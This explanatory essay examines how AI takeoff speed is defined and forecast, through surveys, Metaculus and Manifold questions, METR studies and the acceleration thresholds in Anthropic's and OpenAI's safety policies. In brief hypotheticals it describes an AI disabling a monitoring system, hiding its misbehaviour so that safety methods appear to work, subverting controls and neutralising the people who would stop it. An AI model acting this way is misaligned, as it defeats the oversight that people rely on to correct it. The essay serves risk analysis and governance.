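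Erdil put the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20%, and Patel put Kokotajlo's figure above 50%. Erdil thought the evidence for such a loop was too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo thought AI companies were getting close to fully automating their research and were slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027. He expected AI's current weaknesses, such as needing so much data to learn, to disappear relatively quickly after that.

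Erdil added that he and Christiano disagree on the same question. So on self-improvement, Christiano is now closer to Kokotajlo, who expected a fast takeoff, than to Erdil. Christiano may not have changed his view, since he already expected an intelligence explosion when people were calling his view "slow".

Even a precise disagreement like this one can be about timelines as well as takeoff. Suppose Kokotajlo gives an 80% chance that AI research is fully automated within three years and a 65% chance that automation then leads to an explosion in that period, for an overall probability of 52%. Erdil could reach about 20% by accepting the 80% but giving the explosion only a 25% chance, which would be a disagreement about takeoff. He could also get there by accepting the 65% but giving automation only a 30% chance, which would be a disagreement about timelines. Erdil's emphasis on the feedback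 loop suggests that takeoff is a large part of the difference, but we can't tell how large from his overall figure.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's headline dates are a poor measure of how much they disagree. Erdil's median for "full automation" is 2040, while Kokotajlo's date of 2027 is for the automation of AI research. If "full automation" means all work, much of the 13-year gap could come from the different milestones.

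The forecasts can also differ in what they assume about deliberate slowdowns. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control of AI in a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially. He could hold that view and still expect people to survive if he thought a slowdown was likely enough.

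Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. A 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4, and 50% means even odds, so Erdil would move from 20% to 50% after an observation that is four times as likely if a software-only singularity is coming as if it isn't. Rapidly accelerating software progress at a company whose computing power had stopped growing might be evidence that strong. Faster progress at a company that was also buying many more chips would be weaker evidence, because the chips could explain it.

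## How surveys and forecasting platforms word the question

Survey respondents have only the question's wording to go on, whereas Kokotajlo and Erdil could correct each other when a term was unclear. Small changes in wording can move respondents' answers by decades.

### Two and thirty years after human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom asked about takeoff in a 2012–13 survey, published as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of that point, there would be AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

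AI Impacts put similar questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and its blog listed no newer round as of January 2026. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. Only about 300 of them answered each question about takeoff, according to an earlier version of the paper (2024). In this survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

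| Median probability, given HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | 10% | 75% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions (AI Impacts, 2023) | 10% | 60% |
| Technological progress becomes explosive worldwide (AI Impacts, 2023) | 20% | 80% |

Neither survey asked about any period between 2 and 30 years. Someone who gave the median 2023 answers for vastly better AI would put 10% on a takeoff of under 2 years, 50% on one of 2 to 30 years, and 40% on a longer one or none. The 50% covers both a three-year takeoff, which Bostrom would call moderate, and a 25-year takeoff, which he would call slow.

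The researchers thought explosive technological progress was more likely than AI vastly better than people. These two judgments are consistent, because a very large number of AIs only slightly better than people might transform technology.

Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, but none of their median answers about takeoff changed.

AI Impacts also asked whether an argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct". The argument was that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer was "about even chance". Someone who thinks such an explosion is possible but unlikely could still agree that it "could" happen. A figure caption in the paper restates the result as the likelihood of this speed-up within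 five years of HLMI, but the question doesn't mention HLMI and the caption omits "could".

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, defines an intelligence explosion differently, as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", so that capabilities grow exponentially. This definition covers AI rather than technology in general, and it has no tenfold threshold or five-year limit. It is also slightly inconsistent, because growth is faster than exponential if each generation arrives sooner than the last and improves on it by a larger factor.

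### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts also asked in two ways when AI would outperform people at everything. One wording was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The other was about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both cases, AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

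Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. This 69-year gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

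Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

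A question that measures takeoff from the arrival of "human-level" AI also has this problem. Suppose someone expects vastly better AI in 2060. Takeoff lasts 13 years if human-level AI arrives in 2047, but if it arrives in 2116, the start date falls 56 years after the end date.

AI Impacts' takeoff question mixes the two framings, because it asks about the period from when AI can do every task to when AI is vastly better at all professions. If the word "professions" makes respondents think of later dates, it could account for some of their doubt about a two-year takeoff. In describing the question, the main text of the 2023 results refers to professions, while a figure caption and the report on the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), refer to tasks.

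The answer format also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach a given likelihood, such as 50%. Respondents given the first format put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those given the second put it 17 years away. The takeoff questions all fix the number of years, which makes events seem further off. Asking how many years a takeoff would last might therefore have produced shorter estimates.

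Comparing different surveys is even harder. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI, but defines it as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task. This definition excludes physical work and doesn't require the AI to be cheaper than people. The respondents also differed, since they had chosen to take part in a forecasting exercise about AI progress.

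### Predicting what a panel will think

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The institute asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow progress", "moderate progress" or "rapid progress" best described AI. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute at first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

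*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the experts' answers were not probabilities. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, but only the second thinks "rapid" has any chance of winning a majority. According to an update in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute has since corrected the wording in its report.

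The labels can also mislead. All three scenarios describe how capable AI will be in 2030, so "rapid" refers to progress between now and then. AI could reach the rapid scenario by 2030 and improve slowly afterwards.

### Questions about economic growth

The Metaculus question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) uses Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff almost word for word. In April 2025, 221 forecasters put the chance at 57%, and the figure was the same that October. On a companion question about an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, 45 forecasters put the chance at 61% in September 2025. Forecasting on both questions closes around the start of 2030, but they are not due to resolve until about 2050, so forecasters will not be able to update their forecasts in response to growth after the close.

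Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, wanted to test the view that AI won't cause very high growth. The resulting Metaculus question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), asks whether world GDP will grow by 30% or more in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. In October 2025, 174 forecasters gave this a 58% chance. A "yes" doesn't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one, because 30% growth could come one year after human-level AI or 14 years after, and could arrive gradually or suddenly.

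Barnett also bet the economist Bryan Caplan that such growth would happen before 2043. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a question titled *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043?* For the answer to be yes, inflation-adjusted world output in some year must exceed 130% of the highest output in any earlier year. The figures can come from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or another highly credible institution, and Barnett can exclude any he considers unreliable.

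Comparing output with its previous peak prevents a recovery from counting as a takeoff. If output falls from 100 to 70 during a war and returns to 100 the next year, it has grown by 43% that year without exceeding its old peak.

Forecasts for this event differ widely even though the wording is nearly the same:

| Where and when | Forecast for output above 130% of its previous peak |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 (37 forecasters) | 16% by 2043 |
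| Metaculus, October 2025 (114 forecasters) | 25% by December 2035; 50% by January 2055 |
| Manifold, undated | 45% by 2043 |

The 16% comes from the Metaculus question *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product*, where forecasters gave Caplan an 84.4% chance of winning. The second Metaculus forecast is hard to reconcile with this one, since an event can't be more likely by 2035 than by 2043. Some forecasters may have changed their minds in the ten months between the two. Different people also answered each question, and small groups can disagree a lot even when the criteria are clear.

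In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), forecasters estimate the time between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% above every earlier year. They can give a negative number, so the growth can come before or after AGI. In October 2025 the median was 3.4 years, and the middle half of the distribution ran from −1.6 to 13.7. The title, read literally, seems to make a positive number mean that growth comes before AGI, though forecasters probably meant the opposite.

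### From a first general AI to superintelligence

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is the Metaculus question closest to Bostrom's measure. Its end point is the arrival of superintelligence. The estimate was 42 months in November 2024, 30 in July 2025 and 33 in late October 2025, when 332 people had given forecasts. The July distribution was very wide, with a 25% chance of less than eight months, a 25% chance of more than ten years and a 12% chance of more than 50 years.

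Forecasts of takeoff length depend heavily on the end point. Barnett's version of the question, which ends with a superintelligent "oracle" (an AI that answers questions), had a median of 22 months in October 2025, ten months shorter. Metaculus has defined superintelligent AI as able to match the best humans at anything people could do in 2021, including sports and serving food, though the AI is allowed to design robots to do these things. Under that definition, slow progress in robotics could lengthen the takeoff even if AI had long surpassed every scientist.

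Metaculus also has separate questions on when "weakly general" and "general" AI will arrive. On 20 March 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, the estimates were April 2028 and August 2032, which are 52 months apart. The October forecast had superintelligence arriving only 33 months after weakly general AI, so combining the forecasts would put superintelligence before general AI. They don't strictly contradict each other, because medians can't be subtracted like this and the forecasts come from different months and different groups of people, but the mismatch is a good reason not to calculate a takeoff speed by combining separate questions.

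The Manifold question *When will a fast take-off scenario occur* counts a takeoff as fast only if superintelligence and major social, political or environmental disruption both occur within six months of AGI. One possible answer is "After 2030 / Never", so a fast takeoff in 2031, a slow takeoff and no takeoff all count as the same result.

Another Manifold question relies on two monthly polls run by its creator, one on whether AGI exists and one on whether superintelligence exists, with neither term defined. The takeoff starts in the first month that most respondents say AGI exists and ends when most say superintelligence does. This is easy to resolve, but it measures how quickly opinion changes. If people took a year to notice AGI and a month to notice superintelligence, the measured takeoff would be 11 months too short.

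### Where resolution goes wrong

Metaculus defines general AI by a list of tests, and such lists go out of date. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask difficult questions to try to tell it from a person. Both sides can send text, images and audio. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something similar. According to a copy of the criteria on Manifold, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a particular set of exam questions, and at least 90% on interview-level programming problems. These requirements looked like a reasonable sample of human ability when Metaculus wrote them. Once AI can pass most of them, the date it meets the definition depends on whichever is left. AI could automate most research before anyone asked it to build the model car. It could also be able to build the car but still be unable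 to run a small business.

A question's starting point can also come too early. A Manifold user has opened a market on whether it will be "absurd to call" the system that resolves Metaculus' question AGI. Manifold's *Within how many years after AGI has been achieved* asks how soon nominal US GDP will double, counting from a widely recognised public declaration that AI has achieved AGI or passed the Turing test. Passing the Turing test, which is a test of conversation, could start the count years before AI can do most jobs. Nominal GDP is also a poor measure of growth because it includes inflation. With 7% inflation and no real growth, it would double in about ten years.

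Even people who agree on a definition may have trouble dating the start of takeoff. Metaculus has asked how long the first AGI will have existed before its public announcement, as historians eventually date it. The median forecast was 1,210 hours (about 50 days), with a 17% chance of more than 10,000 hours (over a year). A year's uncertainty hardly matters for a takeoff that lasts several decades, but it makes a question about a six-month takeoff almost impossible to settle.

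Data can also change after forecasters have answered. If statisticians first estimate growth at 29% and later revise it to 31%, a question with a 30% threshold needs to specify which figure counts. Barnett's Manifold criteria accept a figure from any of several institutions, so one estimate of 31% would resolve the question as "yes" even if two others were 28% and 29%. Benchmark results can change too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. At the time, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, on METR's measure. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed, so people who answered after that could know about a model that the stated baseline left out.

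The most serious fault is that nobody can settle a question after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff that kills everyone, a 20% chance of a fast takeoff that people survive, and a 50% chance of a slow takeoff that people survive. The chance of a fast takeoff is 50% overall, but only 29% (20/70) in the cases where bettors survive to collect their winnings. A market of sensible bettors would therefore greatly understate the chance they give to a fast takeoff. Metaculus doesn't require forecasters to bet money, but they have the same incentive if they care about their scores.

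### The pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

Questions about the pace of AI research avoid the need to define human-level AI. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record on unrelated questions. METR ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute.

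They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Suppose it had grown tenfold a year, or a millionfold over the six years. A threefold acceleration would require another millionfold increase in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

METR estimated how much computation older algorithms would need to match a later model, allowing developers about three months to adapt the algorithms. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge when two models had the same economic value, because no single benchmark can compare models of very different ability. This avoids tying the question to a test that AI will soon master, but resolving the question would require a real panel.

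The baseline also affects how hard the threshold is to reach. If effective compute sped up as much as Epoch AI's capabilities index did in April 2024, just after the baseline period, progress was already 1.9 times the baseline rate, and a further 1.6-fold acceleration would be enough. METR's summary describes the threshold as the progress from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 happening every year, which would be harder to reach. The forecast also concerns observed acceleration, so acceleration from a huge increase in chips would count even if AI had done none of the research.

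| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The two groups nearly agree in the second row, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates. Both groups thought superhuman scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks would reveal little, since many of them already expected AI to reach that level by 2027. The experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

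The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Part of the reason may be that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The medians could easily change in a larger survey, since this one had only 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

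### A model question

A better question would settle all six of the choices that a definition of takeoff speed requires. For example:

> Assume that governments and companies do not deliberately delay AI development by more than three months in total. How many days will pass between the first day any company has an AI that matches an experienced professional on 90% of 500 secret remote-work projects and the first day any company has one that beats a team of ten leading specialists on 90% of the same 500? Unreleased AI counts. The AI may not cost more than the people it is compared with. A panel named in advance will judge the work without knowing who did it.

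| Choice | Answer | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Start | AI matches a professional on 90% of projects | Ignores physical work and the hardest 10% of projects |
| End | AI beats ten specialists on 90% of projects | Superintelligence could be far beyond this |
| Quantity | Share of projects on which AI meets the standard | Projects could leak or become outdated |
| Clock | Calendar days | Ignores how much more people can do with AI's help |
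| Whose AI | Any company's, including unreleased models | Companies must give the panel access |
| Condition | No more than three months of deliberate delay | A longer delay makes the question void |

Replacing old projects would keep the test relevant, but AI would then face a different test at the end of takeoff than at the start. Keeping the same projects is probably better for a takeoff of a few years. Judges may struggle to compare two pieces of work that are both better than anything they could produce, so the projects should have results that people can check, such as a working program or a successful prediction. That would favour the kinds of work where AI already improves fastest.

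A survey could ask half of the forecasters for the probability of various takeoff lengths and the other half for the takeoff length at various probabilities. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether the question format had affected them.

Because of this condition, the result could underestimate how fast AI could improve if nobody intervened. Governments are more likely to intervene if AI is improving alarmingly fast, so the takeoffs that remain uninterrupted may be slower than those that intervention prevented.

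The question cannot be resolved if everyone is dead, however it is worded. The organisers could instead score forecasters on an earlier result, such as the share of projects on which AI beats the specialists three months after takeoff starts. That would reward forecasters for thinking carefully about the first part of takeoff, but it would help little if the whole takeoff lasted only a few weeks.

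## Which measures matter for safety and governance decisions

A measure of takeoff speed matters for a decision only if a different result would change that decision. A finance ministry preparing for mass unemployment needs to know when companies will replace workers with AI. A safety team needs to know how much research it can finish before AI becomes dangerous, which may happen years before employment changes.

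### The point of no return

Kokotajlo suggests working backwards from the point of no return, when it becomes too late to do much about the risks from AI. That point could come well before an AI seizes power, perhaps on the day a company deploys the AI or finishes training it, or even earlier if people make irreversible mistakes with weaker systems. Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence over an extended period instead of on a single day. A commenter proposed looking for the period when the risk rises fastest.

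His general argument is that rapid growth and the point of no return may depend on different AI abilities, and that each follows the relevant abilities after its own delay. Suppose AI becomes good enough at politics in 2028 to entrench a dangerous faction within a year, and good enough at most jobs in 2029 to transform the economy within four. The point of no return then comes in 2029 and rapid growth in 2033. Other numbers could reverse the order, so the argument shows only that the two dates could be far apart.

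Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return will probably come first, because it could happen in several ways without much economic change. An AI may only have to neutralise the people who would stop it. If a company's safety method has failed without anyone noticing, many respected people will already be saying that it works, and the AI only has to support them. AI persuasion tools could also damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on what to do. Destruction may also be easier than growth. Kokotajlo counted dozens of actors who could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none who could noticeably speed up the world economy.

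Growth might even slow at first. A commenter quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required costly restructuring. Such a technology can initially reduce output.

A long list of scenarios doesn't show how likely they are, and Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could instead come years after growth speeds up. The point of no return would be a poor measure of takeoff, because nobody could be sure at the time that it had passed. It's more useful for choosing between measures, since a measure that changes only after that point can't help anyone reduce the risk.

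### Warning time, safety work and leads

Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the first possible point of no return, there are smaller failures to learn from, the most important AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several projects have similar AI, and the world has already become strange. He admits that this definition is imprecise but prefers it to a precise measure of something less important. Some of these conditions can be quantified.

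One useful measure is warning time, the interval between visible danger and irreversible harm. Suppose a company catches its AI trying to disable a monitoring system in January and tells the government in April, and the harm becomes irreversible in December. The company has 11 months' warning and the government has eight, which is enough time for an emergency order that takes two months but not for a law that takes 18. Warning time doesn't depend on the total length of the takeoff. A five-year takeoff whose first visible failure comes in the final month leaves less time to respond than a one-year takeoff whose first visible failure comes at the start.

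How much safety work people can do in that time also depends on how much AI helps them, which the work-based clock accounts for. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because success is harder to measure. For example, an AI that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look successful. Suppose superintelligence requires six more years of capabilities research at the old pace. If AI makes that research three times as fast and safety research only 1.5 times as fast, superintelligence arrives in two years, and by then safety researchers have done three years' worth of work instead of six.

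Chan and colleagues also define an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. If a company that reviews all its code starts producing eight times as much but can review only three times as much, the share it reviews falls to about 38%. AI could also narrow the gap by helping with reviews or making fewer mistakes than people.

The leading project's advantage over its rivals can be measured in months or in capability, and the better unit depends on the decision. A company that is six months ahead can pause for up to six months before a rival catches up, whether both are improving quickly or slowly. But if everyone progresses twice as fast, a six-month lead is twice as large a gap in capability. The larger gap makes the leader's model more dangerous if it misuses its advantage, and more valuable to a thief.

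Faster progress also widens the gap between internal and public systems. If a company's score on a capability index rises by 15 points a year and it withholds each model for four months, it is five points ahead of what the public can use. At 30 points a year, the same delay puts it ten points ahead. Brinsa points out that an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor, so outsiders who wait for a public release could miss the best time to intervene.

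### Matching measures to decisions

| Decision | Measure it needs most | How another measure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When to pause AI development | Warning time left, compared with the time needed to agree on a pause | Output might not speed up until after the point of no return |
| What companies should report | Capabilities of internal models and the acceleration of research | Public models may be months behind |
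| When to do safety research | Safety work possible before AI becomes dangerous | Calendar time leaves out AI's help with the research |
| How to prepare the economy | Share of paid work that AI is replacing, and growth in output | AI may be able to do a job years before companies use it |

Nobody can measure warning time directly because it depends on a future date. People deciding on a pause would have to estimate it from how fast AI research is accelerating and how dangerous current models are. OpenAI's proposed limits, which use perplexity as the measure, avoid part of this problem because they depend on a level of capability rather than speed. But speed still determines how long people have to prepare before AI reaches the next limit.

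Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, its attempts to subvert controls, the distribution of computing power, and capital's share of research spending. Outside researchers could meanwhile estimate computing power and headcount from public sources.

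When to do safety research also depends on which futures people can still influence. A commenter on Kokotajlo's argument said that people should prepare for dangerous scenarios that could happen soon, even if they aren't the most likely, because nobody else will get the chance, while work on later dangers can wait for people who will know more. The commenter added that this would be bad advice if early catastrophes were already unavoidable, or if most of the risk came from problems that are decades away and will take decades to solve.

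### The case for measuring output

Economic measures are better suited to decisions about jobs, because AI can't replace workers until companies use it. Speed matters because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain. Suppose AI displaces 10% of workers and retraining programmes can handle 2% of the workforce each year. The programmes can keep up if the change takes ten years, but if it takes two, 6% of the workforce will still be waiting to retrain at the end.

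To detect this problem, a government would need to watch wages and employment as well as output, because output can grow whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. Output growth is still useful for estimating how much extra income is available to tax, which affects how generously the government can support people who lose their jobs.

Economic output also helps to track public awareness. Most voters don't follow capability scores, but they would probably notice if the economy started growing by 20% a year. If Christiano is right that growth will speed up before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, governments could have time and public support to act. Statistical agencies publish output figures regularly, while the companies doing AI research hold most of the evidence about how fast it is accelerating.

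However, world output may respond late. Another commenter suggested watching the share prices of AI companies, which can rise as soon as investors expect larger profits. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be much better than world output, though some of his objections would still apply. For example, a government project that kept its AI off the market might not affect share prices.

### Thresholds in company policies

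AI companies already use measures of acceleration in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated AI research. One of the two ways the company can reach it is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

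The other is a "dramatic acceleration". This requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

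The policy counts growth in computing power as part of progress. In its example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means getting two years' growth in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. That would normally take three years, so the software progress multiplier is 3.

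The replacement route has no such conversion. An AI that could barely replace Anthropic's researchers, at up to five times their cost, might not do any more research than they did.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

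| Threshold | Speed of all AI progress | Software multiplier | Uplift of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Up to 1.2 | Up to 1.5 | Up to 2 |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | 2 | 3 | About 7 |
| OpenAI, Critical (faster generations) | 5 | 9 | About 54 |

These conversions assume that AI causes the whole acceleration, that software normally supplies half of progress, and that compute keeps growing at its usual rate. The last column uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. The figures for "High" are maximums, because giving every researcher an assistant probably helps less than making every researcher twice as fast.

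Cotra estimates that Anthropic's threshold requires a higher uplift, of about ten. Cotra starts from an estimate that software progress must be two to three times as fast, then squares this to allow for limited computing power, which gives an uplift of about four to nine. Cotra then raises the figure because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift needed to maintain double speed rises over time.

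The two companies also attach different decisions to their thresholds. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. At its threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, complete ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results subject to outside review. These plans do not include a pause, and Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

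### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. A company could triple its rate of progress and still need all its researchers, and a test for full automation would not detect that speedup.

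METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It also urged Anthropic to report evidence that could give earlier warning.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low but was less sure of that rating, because models had become too good for its best task-based tests. Estimates of acceleration therefore mattered more. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.

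In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". This was fairly close to Anthropic's report, despite seeming to contradict it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic's private report also allowed for a factor above 2, although Brinsa says the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Someone who gave a 30% chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold could agree with all of these statements.

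METR's stronger complaint was that the public report understated the acceleration. METR thought Anthropic should have described the 1.97 implied by one of its indicators as roughly 2. In the policy's example, effective compute grows 76-fold in a year with a factor of 1.97 and 81-fold with a factor of 2. No current measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two. The confidence interval for METR's own main estimate in October, 1.5 to 2.8, corresponds to growth between 27-fold and 470-fold.

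The estimate was 1.97, so "less than 2" was true but gave readers a poor idea of how close it was to 2. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before the November debate, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than 2" sounds reassuring, while "1.5 or more" sounds like a warning.

The definition matters more than the rounding. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as before and twice as fast as it would now be without AI. METR's October estimates imply that progress was only about 1.67 times as fast as it would have been without AI, so on a strict reading Anthropic had not met the threshold. If AI causes 80% of the increase, progress would have to be 2.67 times as fast as before to meet it.

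But "the rate we'd expect" could mean the rate Anthropic would have forecast from earlier trends. That reading makes better sense of the requirement that automation be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. If the doubling were measured against progress without AI, AI would be responsible for all of it. Cotra doesn't draw this distinction and concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold.

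The choice of baseline matters about as much. The policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier stretch of at least three model generations, while METR's main comparison is with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose a company's score rose by 15 points a year on average, but by 18 a year during its best three generations. If it now rises by 30 a year, progress is twice as fast as the average and 1.67 times as fast as the best stretch. News reports can use yet another baseline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's faster trend starts in October 2025, so the company was already on that trend by November 2025.

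Anthropic then changed its answer, as Zinner traces through three versions of the prospectus for its planned share sale. In the first, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, on 2 November, it admitted that this had occurred before and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

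One day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

A good reason to let a threshold depend on expectations as well as past results is that past results alone would give little warning in a fast takeoff. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and needs three models to be confident that its progress has doubled in speed. It would find out nine months late, after making progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace.

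The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic doesn't say in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model during its assessment but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Its policy recommends that any developer that meets it make a strong case that even its own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. That standard is for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not committed to meeting it alone.
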